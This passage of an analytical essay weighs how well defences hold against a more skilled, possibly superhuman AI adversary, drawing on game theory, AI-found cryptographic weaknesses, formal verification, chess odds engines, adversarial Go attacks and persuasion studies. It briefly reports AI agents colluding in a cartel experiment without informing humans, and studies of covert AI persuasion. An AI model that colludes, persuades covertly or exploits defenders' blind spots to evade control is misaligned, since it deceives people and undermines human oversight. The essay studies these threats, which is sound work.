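No one offered the OpenAI agents a reason to inform, either. Few of them thought about reporting, and of those, some saw no easy way to reach a person and others concluded that it was not their job. Human cartel members had an official way to confess from 1978, but few used it until 1993, when the Justice Department guaranteed what they would get in return.

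## Defences that hold against any opponent, and defences that need a limited one

Strategic skill differs from speed, scale and coordination because in some games more of it gains nothing. In matching pennies, two players secretly choose heads or tails. One wins a dollar if the choices match, and the other wins it if they differ. A player who chooses by tossing a fair coin breaks even on average, because no opponent, however intelligent, can predict the toss. People who rely on their own judgement do worse. In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger of Bell Labs built a machine that looked for simple patterns in people's choices, and it won about 53% of nearly 10,000 rounds.

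Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. In 1928, John von Neumann proved that in any two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of choices, each player has a best way to randomise, which secures at least a certain average result whatever the other player does. For a defender, that result is the minimax guarantee, the worst average result that any opponent can force.

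Suppose one guard protects two targets, worth 3 and 1, and a thief attacks one of them. The thief gets the contents if the guard is at the other target and nothing otherwise. If the guard covers the first target with probability p, an attack on it costs 3(1 − p) on average and an attack on the second costs p. The thief will choose whichever is larger, so the guard does best by making them equal:

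3(1 − p) = p, which gives p = 3/4.

The expected loss is then 0.75 wherever the thief goes. The guard could even publish the 3/4 figure, as long as nobody learns where the guard will be tonight.

| How often the guard covers the first target | Average loss to a naive thief, who always attacks the first target | Average loss to a clever thief |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 1 |
| 3/4 of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 |
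| Half the time | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The best randomised schedule gives a skilled thief no advantage, but it also stops the guard from gaining from a thief's mistakes. If a fraction x of thieves are naive, a guard who always covers the first target loses 1 − x on average, which is less than 0.75 when more than a quarter of thieves are naive. A guard who knows the local thieves may therefore have good reason to give up the guarantee. The results will look excellent for years, but they will get worse if the thieves become cleverer, even though the guard has changed nothing.

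The guarantee also applies only to the average loss. A thief who attacks the first target still takes all 3 one time in four. That is acceptable for a shop that can restock, but not for a defender who could not survive a single loss.

### Security patrols

In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began to use a program called ARMOR to randomise their road checkpoints and dog patrols. Its designers, a group led by the computer scientist Milind Tambe, assumed a perfect attacker, who could watch the airport for as long as necessary, learn how often the police covered each place and choose the best target. Later programs dropped that assumption. PROTECT, which the US Coast Guard started using in Boston in 2011, assumed that attackers make mistakes of a predictable kind, following a model from economics called quantal response. If target i is worth U(i) to the attacker after allowing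 for the chance of capture, the probability of an attack on it is

e^(λU(i)) / Σ e^(λU(j)),

where the sum covers all the targets. The number λ measures skill. At λ = 0 the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows, the attacker almost always picks the best target.

Against a thief with λ = 1, the guard in the example does best by covering the first target about 88% of the time, which lowers the expected loss from 0.75 to about 0.69. But a perfect thief would attack the second target and take 0.88 on average. The guard therefore saves 0.06 against the fallible thief but would lose an extra 0.13 to a perfect one.

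Experiments with people suggest that such gains are real. In 2011, Yang and colleagues asked volunteers to choose which of eight gates to attack, after telling them how often guards covered each one. Schedules based on quantal response usually led to smaller losses for the defender than schedules designed for a perfect attacker. Field evidence comes from wildlife parks, where attacks are common enough to count. In 2020, Xu and colleagues reported trials in Uganda and Cambodia in which rangers visited areas that a model had classed as high, medium or low risk, without knowing which was which. The rangers found the most snares and other signs of poaching in the high-risk areas. Nobody can evaluate the airport patrols in this way, because attacks on airports are too rare.

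These successes depend on the attackers being human. The poaching model learned from where people had set snares, and the patrol model's λ was estimated from people playing games on a screen. Chess engines can exploit human error in the same way. An adversary with better judgement would behave as if λ were higher, and one that worked out the model might attack where the model predicted it would not.

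Even a schedule designed for a perfect attacker can fail if its designer misjudges what the attacker wants. In the guard problem, the thief's gain is the guard's loss, so any mistake by the thief helps the guard. Real attackers and defenders often value targets differently. Police who expect terrorists to seek publicity might leave a fuel depot lightly guarded, and an attacker with other aims could do enormous damage there. A defender keeps the minimax guarantee only by planning around its own losses and ignoring the attacker's likely preferences. This matters for an AI adversary, whose preferences may be unlike those of any attacker the police have met.

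### The advantage of a larger machine

Real players often follow a routine instead of tossing a coin every time. Game theorists have studied how much a more complex opponent can gain from this by modelling players as finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states. An automaton's state determines its next move, and its state and the opponent's move together determine its next state. The number of states measures how complex a strategy the automaton can follow. For example, copying the opponent's last move in a game with two possible moves requires two states.

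Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, studied two finite automata playing a zero-sum game repeatedly. Each player picks a machine before the game, possibly at random, and cannot intervene afterwards. As both machines grow, the average result approaches the value of a single round, which is what perfect randomisation would secure. This holds even if one machine's size is a polynomial in the other's, such as its square or its tenth power.

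A survey by Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, states the theorem more generally. Let Val(H) be the value of one round to player 1, and let Val(H(n, m(n))) be the value of the endless game when player 1's machine has n states and player 2's has m(n). If

log m(n) / n → 0 as n → ∞,

then

lim inf Val(H(n, m(n))) ≥ Val(H).

The first line means that m grows more slowly than any exponential function of n. The second means that, once the machines are large, player 1 does at least about as well as in a single round. So the larger machine gains no lasting advantage unless it is exponentially larger.

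In the proof, player 1 draws n moves at random from the best mix and builds a machine that repeats them for ever. Any one fixed way of playing against this list has a chance of at most e^(−Cn) of beating it by more than a margin ε over n rounds, where C is a positive number that depends on ε. An opposing machine with m states has at most m ways of continuing from any point, so the chance that at least one of them succeeds is at most m × e^(−Cn). This bound shrinks towards zero as n grows, unless m grows exponentially with n.

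If player 1 repeats a list of k coin tosses in matching pennies, an exponentially larger machine can win by memorising the list. There are 2^k possible lists, and the machine needs roughly one state for each. Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, showed that prediction becomes possible in general at about this size. With more than 2.001^k states, the larger machine wins nearly every round in the long run. It already comes close with about 1.999^k, so there is no sudden jump at 2^k.

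The theorem offers less protection than "exponentially larger" suggests. A memory of k bits can be in 2^k states. A machine that repeats a list of 1,000 moves has 1,000 states, and an opponent with 2^1000 states needs only 1,000 bits of memory, far less than a phone has. The theorem therefore protects a simple routine against other simple routines, but hardly against a modern computer. It also compares machines only by memory size. Machines with equal memory may differ greatly in how well they use it, and this accounts for most differences in strategic skill.

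An opponent with no limit on memory can eventually predict any fixed machine, even one that reacts to the opponent's moves. The opponent lists every machine with the same number of states, deletes those that do not fit the play so far, and predicts the move that most of the rest would make. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining machines. If each player has two possible moves, there are at most 2^n × n^(2n) machines with n states. For ten states that is about 2^76, so the opponent makes at most 76 mistakes, however long the game lasts. For 1,000 states the limit is about 21,000 mistakes.

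In the guard problem, a thief who can predict every move always attacks the unguarded target. If the guard follows a fixed list that covers the first target 3/4 of the time, the thief takes 1 on three nights out of four and 3 on the other, an average of 1.5 a night. Once the guard realises this, the best response is to stay at the first target and lose 1 every night. Prediction has then raised the average loss from 0.75 to 1, and further intelligence cannot increase it.

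Changing the routine now and then is not enough to prevent this. *Growing Strategy Sets in Repeated Games* examines a player whose set of strategies keeps expanding. If the number of strategies available at round n grows more slowly than exponentially, an unrestricted opponent can hold the player to the result a fully predictable player would get. Tossing a coin each night meets the required exponential rate, because each toss doubles the number of possible histories. The guard needs only a source of randomness that the thief cannot observe, not a large memory.

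### Moves outside the game

The main weakness of all these guarantees is that they cover only the moves listed in the game. The thief in the example can attack only the first target or the second. A real thief could also bribe whoever tosses the coin, and would then take 1.5 a night without predicting anything. A third building that the guard never thought of as a target would have no protection.

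In 1996, the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed how to recover secret keys by timing how long a computer took to use them. Multiplying some numbers takes slightly longer than multiplying others, so the delays depend on the key. The designers of the encryption had considered an attacker who could read every message, but not one who could also measure these delays. Their mathematics was correct, but programmers still had to change the software so that its timing no longer revealed the key.

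Finding such moves is a strategic skill, close to what Schneier calls hacking. A defender who proves that no listed move works still cannot prove that the list is complete, because it contains only moves the defender has thought of. So a defence can hold against opponents of any ability within its model and still depend on them not thinking of moves outside it.

### Why people trust encryption

Cryptographers have tried harder than most defenders to list every move an attacker could make. They assume that the attacker knows everything about a design except the key, and usually that the attacker can read all the traffic and obtain encrypted versions of chosen messages. In the 1940s, the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that one method, the one-time pad, is safe under these conditions even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. It adds a random key as long as the message, so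 every possible message of that length is equally consistent with what an eavesdropper sees. But users need a new key of that length for every message, so very few people can rely on the method.

Everyday encryption relies on problems that appear to take too long to solve. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^38 possible values. A billion computers, each trying a billion keys a second, would take about ten trillion years to try them all. More speed and scale are therefore little help, and an attacker needs a mathematical shortcut. Nobody has proved that none exists. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) describe the alternative to proof in a joint statement on cryptography: "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them."

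Until recently, nearly all those attempts were human, so they had the same weakness as the wider record of human adversaries. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a shortcut exists, and that human mathematicians would find an existing shortcut one time in ten. Their failure lowers the chance that one exists only to about 9%. If a stronger searcher would find an existing shortcut nine times in ten, its failure lowers that chance to about 1%. The numbers are invented, but they show why decades of human failure might be weak evidence about what a better mathematician could do. In 2026, cryptographers gained a way to test this with AI models.

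### What AI found in 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced in July that Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The model also improved an attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. According to The Hacker News (2026), the model developed and checked the HAWK attack in about 60 hours. The attack reduced the work of recovering a key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Two larger versions also lost much of their security margin but remained impractical to attack.

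Experts had been free to attack HAWK since 2022, and it had passed two rounds of review. It was publicly withdrawn 17 hours after the attack became public, although qtonicquantum points out in *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* that HAWK's designers had been checking the mathematics privately for weeks. Four years of review is short for cryptography, and the purpose of the review was to catch such flaws before anyone relied on the method. HAWK's failure is therefore evidence that human review misses flaws, but not that AI can break systems that people have studied for decades.

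The next results concerned lattice-based cryptography, a more important group of methods. A large quantum computer, if someone built one, could break most of the public-key encryption that websites have used for years. The US standards agency, NIST, has therefore adopted replacements, including ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position appears to be very hard, even for a quantum computer. NIST's lattices have a repeating algebraic structure, which makes the encryption more efficient but gives an attacker something to exploit.

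On 30 November, Anthropic published an attack on lattices with this kind of structure. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that unreleased Claude models found it. Anthropic had shown its results to several outside cryptographers two weeks earlier, and *CIRG's Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography (2026)* gives their view. CIRG is the Cryptography Incident Review Group. The attack needs a quantum computer, and for a fixed number of structured components its running time grows roughly as

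n^(c log n),

where n is the size of each component and c is a constant. This grows far more slowly than an exponential such as 2^n, so making the components larger adds much less security than cryptographers had believed.

An attack can require a number of operations that grows slowly with n but is still too large to be practical. If logarithms are to base 2 and n is 256, the formula gives 2^64 when c is 1 but 2^1024 when c is 16. CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few for the new attack to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The older attacks need far fewer operations, though still too many to be practical. The new attack also gains its advantage as n grows, whereas the standards keep n at 256 and reach higher security by adding components. CIRG nevertheless expects someone to improve the attack soon, and does not know whether the improvements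 will reduce the number of operations needed to break the standards.

Anthropic reported no better attack by an ordinary computer on any mainstream lattice system, and no better attack by a quantum computer on unstructured lattices. Some of its other results strengthened the theory behind unstructured lattices, which CIRG considers meaningful evidence that they are secure. After assessing Anthropic's results, NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to move to them faster.

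CIRG also mentions that OpenAI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponentially long to solve, and that others had used the refutation to build slightly faster attacks on structured lattices with ordinary computers. Computer scientists had assumed the hypothesis in hundreds of arguments because nobody had found a faster way to solve the puzzles.

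The most serious news came on 2 December, when US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption systems already in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to accelerate their move to post-quantum methods. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said that the discoveries did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods.

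In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) tried to work out which algorithms were involved. The NSA had asked organisations to look for 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect a large share of web traffic, but still allowed larger curves and RSA, an older method, as temporary measures. Valsorda infers from this that the 256-bit curves are broken or much weaker than people thought, and can probably be attacked without a quantum computer. Neither company has confirmed this. If Valsorda is right, AI found a weakness in a method that cryptographers proposed in 1985 and had been attacking ever since.

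Because the details are secret, outsiders cannot tell how many resources the attack requires, or how much the models contributed compared with the researchers. Still, two competing companies reported similar findings, and the government acted on them. Both companies also brought forward the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, which they would be unlikely to do just to support an exaggerated claim. For whichever algorithms are affected, the findings support H, that defences hold only against a limited attacker, because people had tested those algorithms for a long time and missed the weakness.

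The same events give some support to R, the claim that defences hold against any attacker. AI models have now attacked NIST's standards and found nothing that comes close to breaking them. This is stronger evidence than people's failure to break them, but it covers only a few months and the models of 2026. Its value also depends on knowing how much effort went into the attacks. CIRG asks AI companies to publish which systems resisted attack and how much effort went into attacking each, because unreported failures can't give anyone confidence in a system.

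The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks the timing is fortunate because the world is already replacing its public-key encryption, so flaws found now can influence the choice of replacements. In the best case, he expects AI to give people real confidence in the hard problems that survive. He also allows for a worse case, in which AI undermines every hard problem that public-key encryption could use.

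CIRG advises relying less on any single problem. It recommends hybrids, which combine two methods so that an attacker must break both, and systems whose owners can replace a method quickly. If each method independently had a 5% chance of failing, the chance of both failing would be 0.25%. The true figure could be much higher, because a mathematician able to break one may be able to break the other. Replacement also comes too late for some secrets. The NSA warns that adversaries are already recording encrypted messages to read later, and new encryption cannot protect messages that have already been recorded.

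### Machine-checked software

Most attacks on computers exploit mistakes in programs rather than weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption. Formal verification can rule out some of those mistakes. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do or must never do. A mathematical proof then shows that the program meets the specification for every possible input, and a small checking program confirms each step. The checker works the same way however clever or dishonest the proof's author is, so people can use a proof from an AI system they do not trust. This partly answers premise 5, that defenders may be unable to trust the help they get from AI.

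Until recently, verification took so much expert labour that few projects attempted it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, cite seL4, the core of an operating system. It has only about 8,700 lines of code, but proving that it meets its specification took years. In October 2026, *Anthropic's LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale (2026)* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem.

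The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of semi-random inputs to check whether it crashes. Fuzzing cannot show that no bugs remain, because a 64-megabyte input can take more than 2^500,000,000 forms. Claude turned the tests into specifications and proved that the programs would not crash on any input up to that size. *OpenNET's Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI (2026)*, a Russian news report, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines. Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One of them, in the widely used library libexpat, let data overflow its assigned space in memory, which attackers commonly exploit to take control.

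These proofs are as strong as the guard's 3/4 for the mistakes they cover. An attacker with unlimited intelligence cannot find an input that crashes the program, because no such input exists. But *EconoTimes' Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points (2026)* explains that the guarantees apply only to 239 specified ways of calling the libraries, and only within a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks, but not other mistakes, such as a password checker that accepts every password.

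The model of the machine can also be wrong. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, credits the project with proving facts about the compiled program, the instructions the processor runs, so nobody has to trust the software that translated it from source code. People must still trust the descriptions of the processor and of Linux, and real hardware sometimes behaves differently from its description. In 2014, researchers showed that reading the same rows of a memory chip very rapidly could change data in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. A proof that assumes memory keeps what the program stored there gives no protection against Rowhammer.

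Specifications are a greater problem, because a checker cannot verify that a statement means what its author intended. The cryptographer Green warns in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results (2026)* that experts often have to check how theorems in AI-written mathematics are worded. Tolmach and Klaus describe an AI system that had to translate into formal language the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The system added the condition that x is a whole number, which made the false claim provable, because no whole number satisfies 3^x = 5 and any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption.

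Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing the need for experts, but the research they cite supports them. In one study, 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements passed the computer's checks, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. An agent rewarded for finishing proofs also has an incentive to make the statements easier to prove. A defender therefore has to rely on AI more as it writes more of the specification.

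One response is to minimise what people must check. In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) described how Google DeepMind's AI agents had verified the code behind Signal, an encrypted messaging service. People guided the writing of the specifications, and the agents then produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. The result rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions, which several experts could read in a few weeks. However, Keles notes that seL4 and other verified systems have had bugs despite years of expert scrutiny.

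Some of what defenders want has no precise specification. Keles observes that correctness is easy to define for a database and much harder for the parts of a program that people see and use. A verified payment system will transfer the exact amount an employee approves to the account the employee enters, even if a fraudulent email persuaded the employee to approve the payment.

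## What superior skill is worth in unequal contests

An employee deceived by a convincing email has no proof to rely on, but often has an employer with more staff, money and computers than the attacker. Wars and break-ins are poor evidence of how far such resources would make up for a gap in skill, because nobody can rerun them with one thing changed. Chess allows a cleaner measurement, because in an odds game the stronger player starts with fewer resources, usually missing a piece, and the two sides can play enough games for the average score to settle.

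Chess players also have a measure of skill, the Elo rating. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

In chess, a 400-point rating lead means an expected score of about 10 to 1. International masters are rated around 2400, most grandmasters are rated above that, and the best engines exceed 3500.

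### An amateur with an extra queen

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested how large a material advantage an ordinary player needs to beat Stockfish 14, an engine rated about 3550. At titotal's rating of about 1100, the Elo formula gives an expected score of one point in 1.3 million games without a handicap. When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten, and when it played without its bishops, two out of four. When Stockfish was missing only a rook, titotal lost about 20 games before drawing one and needed about 30 more to win one, a win rate of roughly 2%.

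The winning method was to avoid obvious mistakes and trade pieces at every chance. A full set is worth 39 points on the usual count (queen 9, rook 5, bishop and knight 3, pawn 1) and a set without its queen is worth 30, so titotal began with 30% more material. If each side then loses its bishops and knights, the count is 27 to 18, a lead of 50%, and Stockfish has fewer pieces to set traps with. An extra rook was worth less than five points in practice because it starts in a corner and does little until late in the game. By then, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference.

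Extra material is also worth less to weaker players, who are less able to use it. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, about 600 to a player rated 1800 and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. The size of a defender's staff or budget is therefore a poor guide to its strength.

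titotal was answering Robert Miles, who compares people fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster and argues that the details hardly matter, because nobody should expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal replies that with enough extra resources an amateur does beat one. A less capable AI system that people control might, for the same reason, defeat a cleverer one that they do not. titotal grants that the experiment gives little idea of what the equivalent of a queen would be in a real conflict.

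### Engines trained for odds games

Stockfish was a poor choice for measuring what skill can achieve without a queen. It looks for the move that does best against the strongest reply, an approach close to minimax. Without a queen, every move loses against the strongest reply, so this method gives little reason to prefer a trap that most people would fall into over a move that just loses slowly.

Volunteers have since adapted another engine, Leela Chess Zero, to play people from bad positions. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, Kaufman puts the training at 100,000 to 500,000 games per network. Another developer, Kolby Mcgowan, adds there that Leela plays these games with a piece missing against networks that imitate human players. The two sides never swap colours, so the network learns to associate one side with handicapped play and the other with human mistakes.

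Leela also needed a different search method. An ordinary engine concentrates on the opponent's best replies, so the longer it searches, the less weight it gives to the chance that the opponent will fall for a trick. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) changes how the program searches the opponent's moves. After a set number of visits to a position, the program freezes the proportions in which it has considered the replies and samples from those proportions from then on.

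Suppose a trap gains five points of material if the opponent misses it and loses one point if the opponent sees it. An ordinary search finds the opponent's best reply and values the trap at −1. A program that freezes the opponent's replies at seven to three in favour of the mistake values the trap at 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 1 = 3.2, however long it searches. Joshi tested both methods by having the program play without a queen against a fixed opponent.

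| Positions examined per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Beyond a certain point, calculating further made the ordinary engine worse at this task, but it made the engine much better when it had a model of a fallible opponent. Joshi reports that adding this model raised the engine's rating by about 150 points against people online.

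However, the new engines do more than exploit human weakness. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), earlier networks coped so badly with missing bishops that they seemed to play as if the bishops were still on the board, so part of the gain came from practice in unfamiliar positions. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* describes Leela retreating a knight to avoid a trade, although the retreat makes its position objectively worse, and steering into odd pawn structures that few people have studied. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, argues that avoiding trades helps against any opponent, not only people, because having eight pieces against nine is better than having four against five.

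### Results against masters

The strictest test took place in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. The human players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while the chess engine Leela used only a few minutes per game and played up to 12 opponents at once on one graphics card. The organisers paid players for wins and draws and banned computer help. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that without a rook, Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2166. A player with a full set of pieces would need a rating of about 2320 to be expected to score as well.

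Every player who beat Leela had an accuracy of at least 97%, while some lost with 92%. Accuracy measures how closely a player's moves match an engine's evaluation. Leela typically complicated the position, and its human opponent's small errors gradually reduced its disadvantage until one serious mistake made the game close.

Blitz games suit it even better, as does a smaller handicap.

| Missing from Leela's side | Opponent | Time allowed | Leela's score |
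|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, average 2166 | Long | 71% |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, average 2714 | Blitz | 75% |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster | Long | 44% |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, grandmaster | Blitz | 88% |
| Queen, in exchange for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | Blitz | 41% |

Benjamin's match was in January 2025. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes Kaufman's account, in which Benjamin won the first two games and Leela drew the last from a lost position. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes the challenge behind Xiong's result. In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player to outscore Leela over 30 blitz games in which it gave up its queen for a knight. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slowest speed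 allowed, and only Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, succeeded. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average.

Kaufman, who helps develop the chess engine Leela, estimates from the Jerusalem games that a player needs a rating of about 2400 to break even against it in a long game with an extra rook, and about 2600 with an extra knight. Most of the rook-odds players were between 12 and 23 years old and probably stronger than their ratings, so the figures probably understate how well Leela played.

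Kaufman also compares Leela's performance without a rook at the two speeds, 2909 in blitz and 2321 in long games, and concludes that playing fast lowers people's performance by about 600 points. The two groups of opponents were very different, though. Leela did better against the stronger players in Jerusalem, with a performance of 2417 against those with titles, and using that figure would reduce the estimate to about 490. On either estimate, forcing people to decide quickly helps an adversary as much as becoming several hundred points stronger.

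Online results probably overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning move on to something harder, while those who lose keep trying, and that many play too fast because Leela does. It compares playing Leela to playing while tired. Players' mistakes feel like their own carelessness, and winning does not feel difficult. A defender who lost this way might tighten its procedures without realising how skilled the opponent was.

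Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, objects that blitz proves nothing, because anyone can make a silly error at that speed. The Jerusalem games largely answer this objection. In the same discussion, Graham Laight argues more generally that a person who starts a queen for a knight ahead would win with good play, so the engine needs a human blunder even to draw. That is true, but few organisations could run for years without blundering.

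### What is left of titotal's conclusion

titotal's experiment measured Stockfish's ability to play without a queen, and other engines turned out to be far better at it. The Jerusalem report says that a person now needs to be close to international master strength to break even in blitz against Leela without its queen. If slow play is worth 600 points here too, the break-even rating in a long game would be about 1800. Someone rated 1100 would then have an expected score of under 2%, compared with the 90% that titotal achieved. This is a rough extrapolation, since Kaufman derived the 600 points from much stronger players and a different handicap. But it would take a very large error to bring the figure back to 90%.

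Although the rules of chess had not changed, anyone who had used titotal's result to decide how large an advantage was safe would have been wrong within about two years. So a defender that holds off today's AI systems with a given advantage in resources knows only that those systems cannot overcome that advantage, and perhaps only that nobody has yet trained them to do so.

The broader claim still holds, because a large enough handicap defeats Leela. A reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played about 15 ordinary games of chess in their life beat Leela after about nine attempts when it played without its bishops and knights. The reader thinks this worked because Leela had few possible moves with only a queen, two rooks and a king behind its pawns. After a few trades, a beginner could check each possible reply for danger. Restricting Leela's moves helped more than trying to outthink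 it, and a company similarly restricts a program when it removes permissions the program does not need.

### A blind spot in Go programs

A much weaker player can also beat a superhuman one without any extra resources. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to defeat a fixed copy of KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, their program won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo after training with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

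The attacking program did not play Go well. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until too late. Deeper search made the attack harder but did not stop it, even at ten million positions a move. The same trick worked on other Go programs. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, learned it from the attacking program's games and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help.

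KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. In 2024, Tseng and colleagues tested that repair and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The second repair repeatedly trained an attacker and a defender against each other, and the third used a different type of neural network. Some repairs stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring. The flaw therefore survived at least the first serious attempts to remove it, even though Go has simple rules and no hidden information.

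A superhuman adversary may have similar blind spots, so measuring its strategic skill by average results can hide a serious weakness. But the attackers found the flaw by playing enormous numbers of games against a copy that could not change, and people defending a company rarely have a copy of whatever is attacking them. An attacker sometimes has better access. For example, a forger may be able to test each email on the defender's own filter.

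### Persuasion

AI systems now beat skilled people not only at chess and Go but also at persuasion, which has no fixed rules or clear winner. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford University, found that AI changed people's minds more than champion debaters did. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to charity.

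That ratio doesn't measure how close the AI came to persuading everybody, and part of the AI's advantage may come from speed and memory rather than better strategy. In an earlier experiment on nearly 77,000 people, published in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI models persuaded mainly by filling their messages with factual claims, and that methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Human debaters use facts too, but they can't recall and type out dozens of relevant ones in a minute.

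Persuasion is also much less effective when the persuader has to hide it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot. For some of them, it quietly argued against their opinion of an economic policy whenever they raised the subject. After eight weeks, this group's views had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point. One conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved opinion by 21 points.

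The people in the covert group may have heard less of the case, because a hidden persuader has to wait for the subject to come up and avoid pressing so hard that the user notices. The result is reassuring about chatbots that secretly try to shift opinion in an election, at least on one policy over two months. It is less reassuring about fraud, because a campaign needs to move the average voter, while a thief needs to fool only one employee who can approve a payment and can give up on everyone else.

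### Skill over long horizons

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Benjamin Edelman argue that superior skill matters less the further ahead one has to plan. The real world is noisy and often chaotic, so small details that nobody has observed can change the outcome of a long plan, and even a far better thinker cannot calculate their effects. Barak and Edelman expect AI's advantage to be greatest in tasks with short horizons and clear feedback, such as writing a program. People could use AI for those tasks while making long-term decisions themselves, and an AI system with long-term aims of its own would then have little advantage over them.

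The mathematics of chaos makes the first step precise. Suppose a forecaster's initial error is ε, the error doubles every d days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ. The forecast then lasts for

T = d × log₂(Δ/ε)

days. Halving the initial error adds only d days. If d is 2, a forecaster with measurements a thousand times as precise sees about 20 days further, not a thousand times as far.

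Weather forecasting roughly follows this pattern. For decades, forecasts of a given accuracy have reached about one day further ahead every ten years, even though computers became thousands of times faster. AI has sped up this progress without removing the limit. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its AI model predicted the path of a tropical cyclone five days ahead about as well as a leading conventional system did three and a half days ahead. The extra day and a half is a limited gain, though a valuable one for anyone who has to evacuate a city.

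Barak and Edelman's argument is strongest when the planner must fix a plan at the start, and weaker when the planner can keep adjusting it, because small advantages then add up. A player who has a 51% chance of winning each round of a game is ahead after 100 rounds about 54% of the time, and after 10,000 rounds about 98% of the time. Casinos make money this way without predicting individual spins of the roulette wheel.

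Leela's games have a similar structure. Leela can't tell from its training which move a particular master will get wrong, but masters make mistakes in complicated positions at a fairly steady rate, and each mistake narrows the gap. A real adversary could exploit repetition only if it had many chances and survived its failures, as an attacker that tries thousands of companies does. An AI system that would be shut down after its first detected attempt has neither advantage, so the noise that Barak and Edelman describe is a serious obstacle for it.

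Data on business leaders fit the view that exceptional reasoning ability does not decide long contests. Using tests from Swedish military service, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer found in 2018 that the median head of a large company was in the top 17% of the population for cognitive ability, which leaves hundreds of thousands of Swedes with higher scores. However, many of those people never wanted to run a company, and the comparison covers only the human range of ability, so it cannot show what would happen if one competitor were far outside that range.

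### Secrecy, allies and new technology

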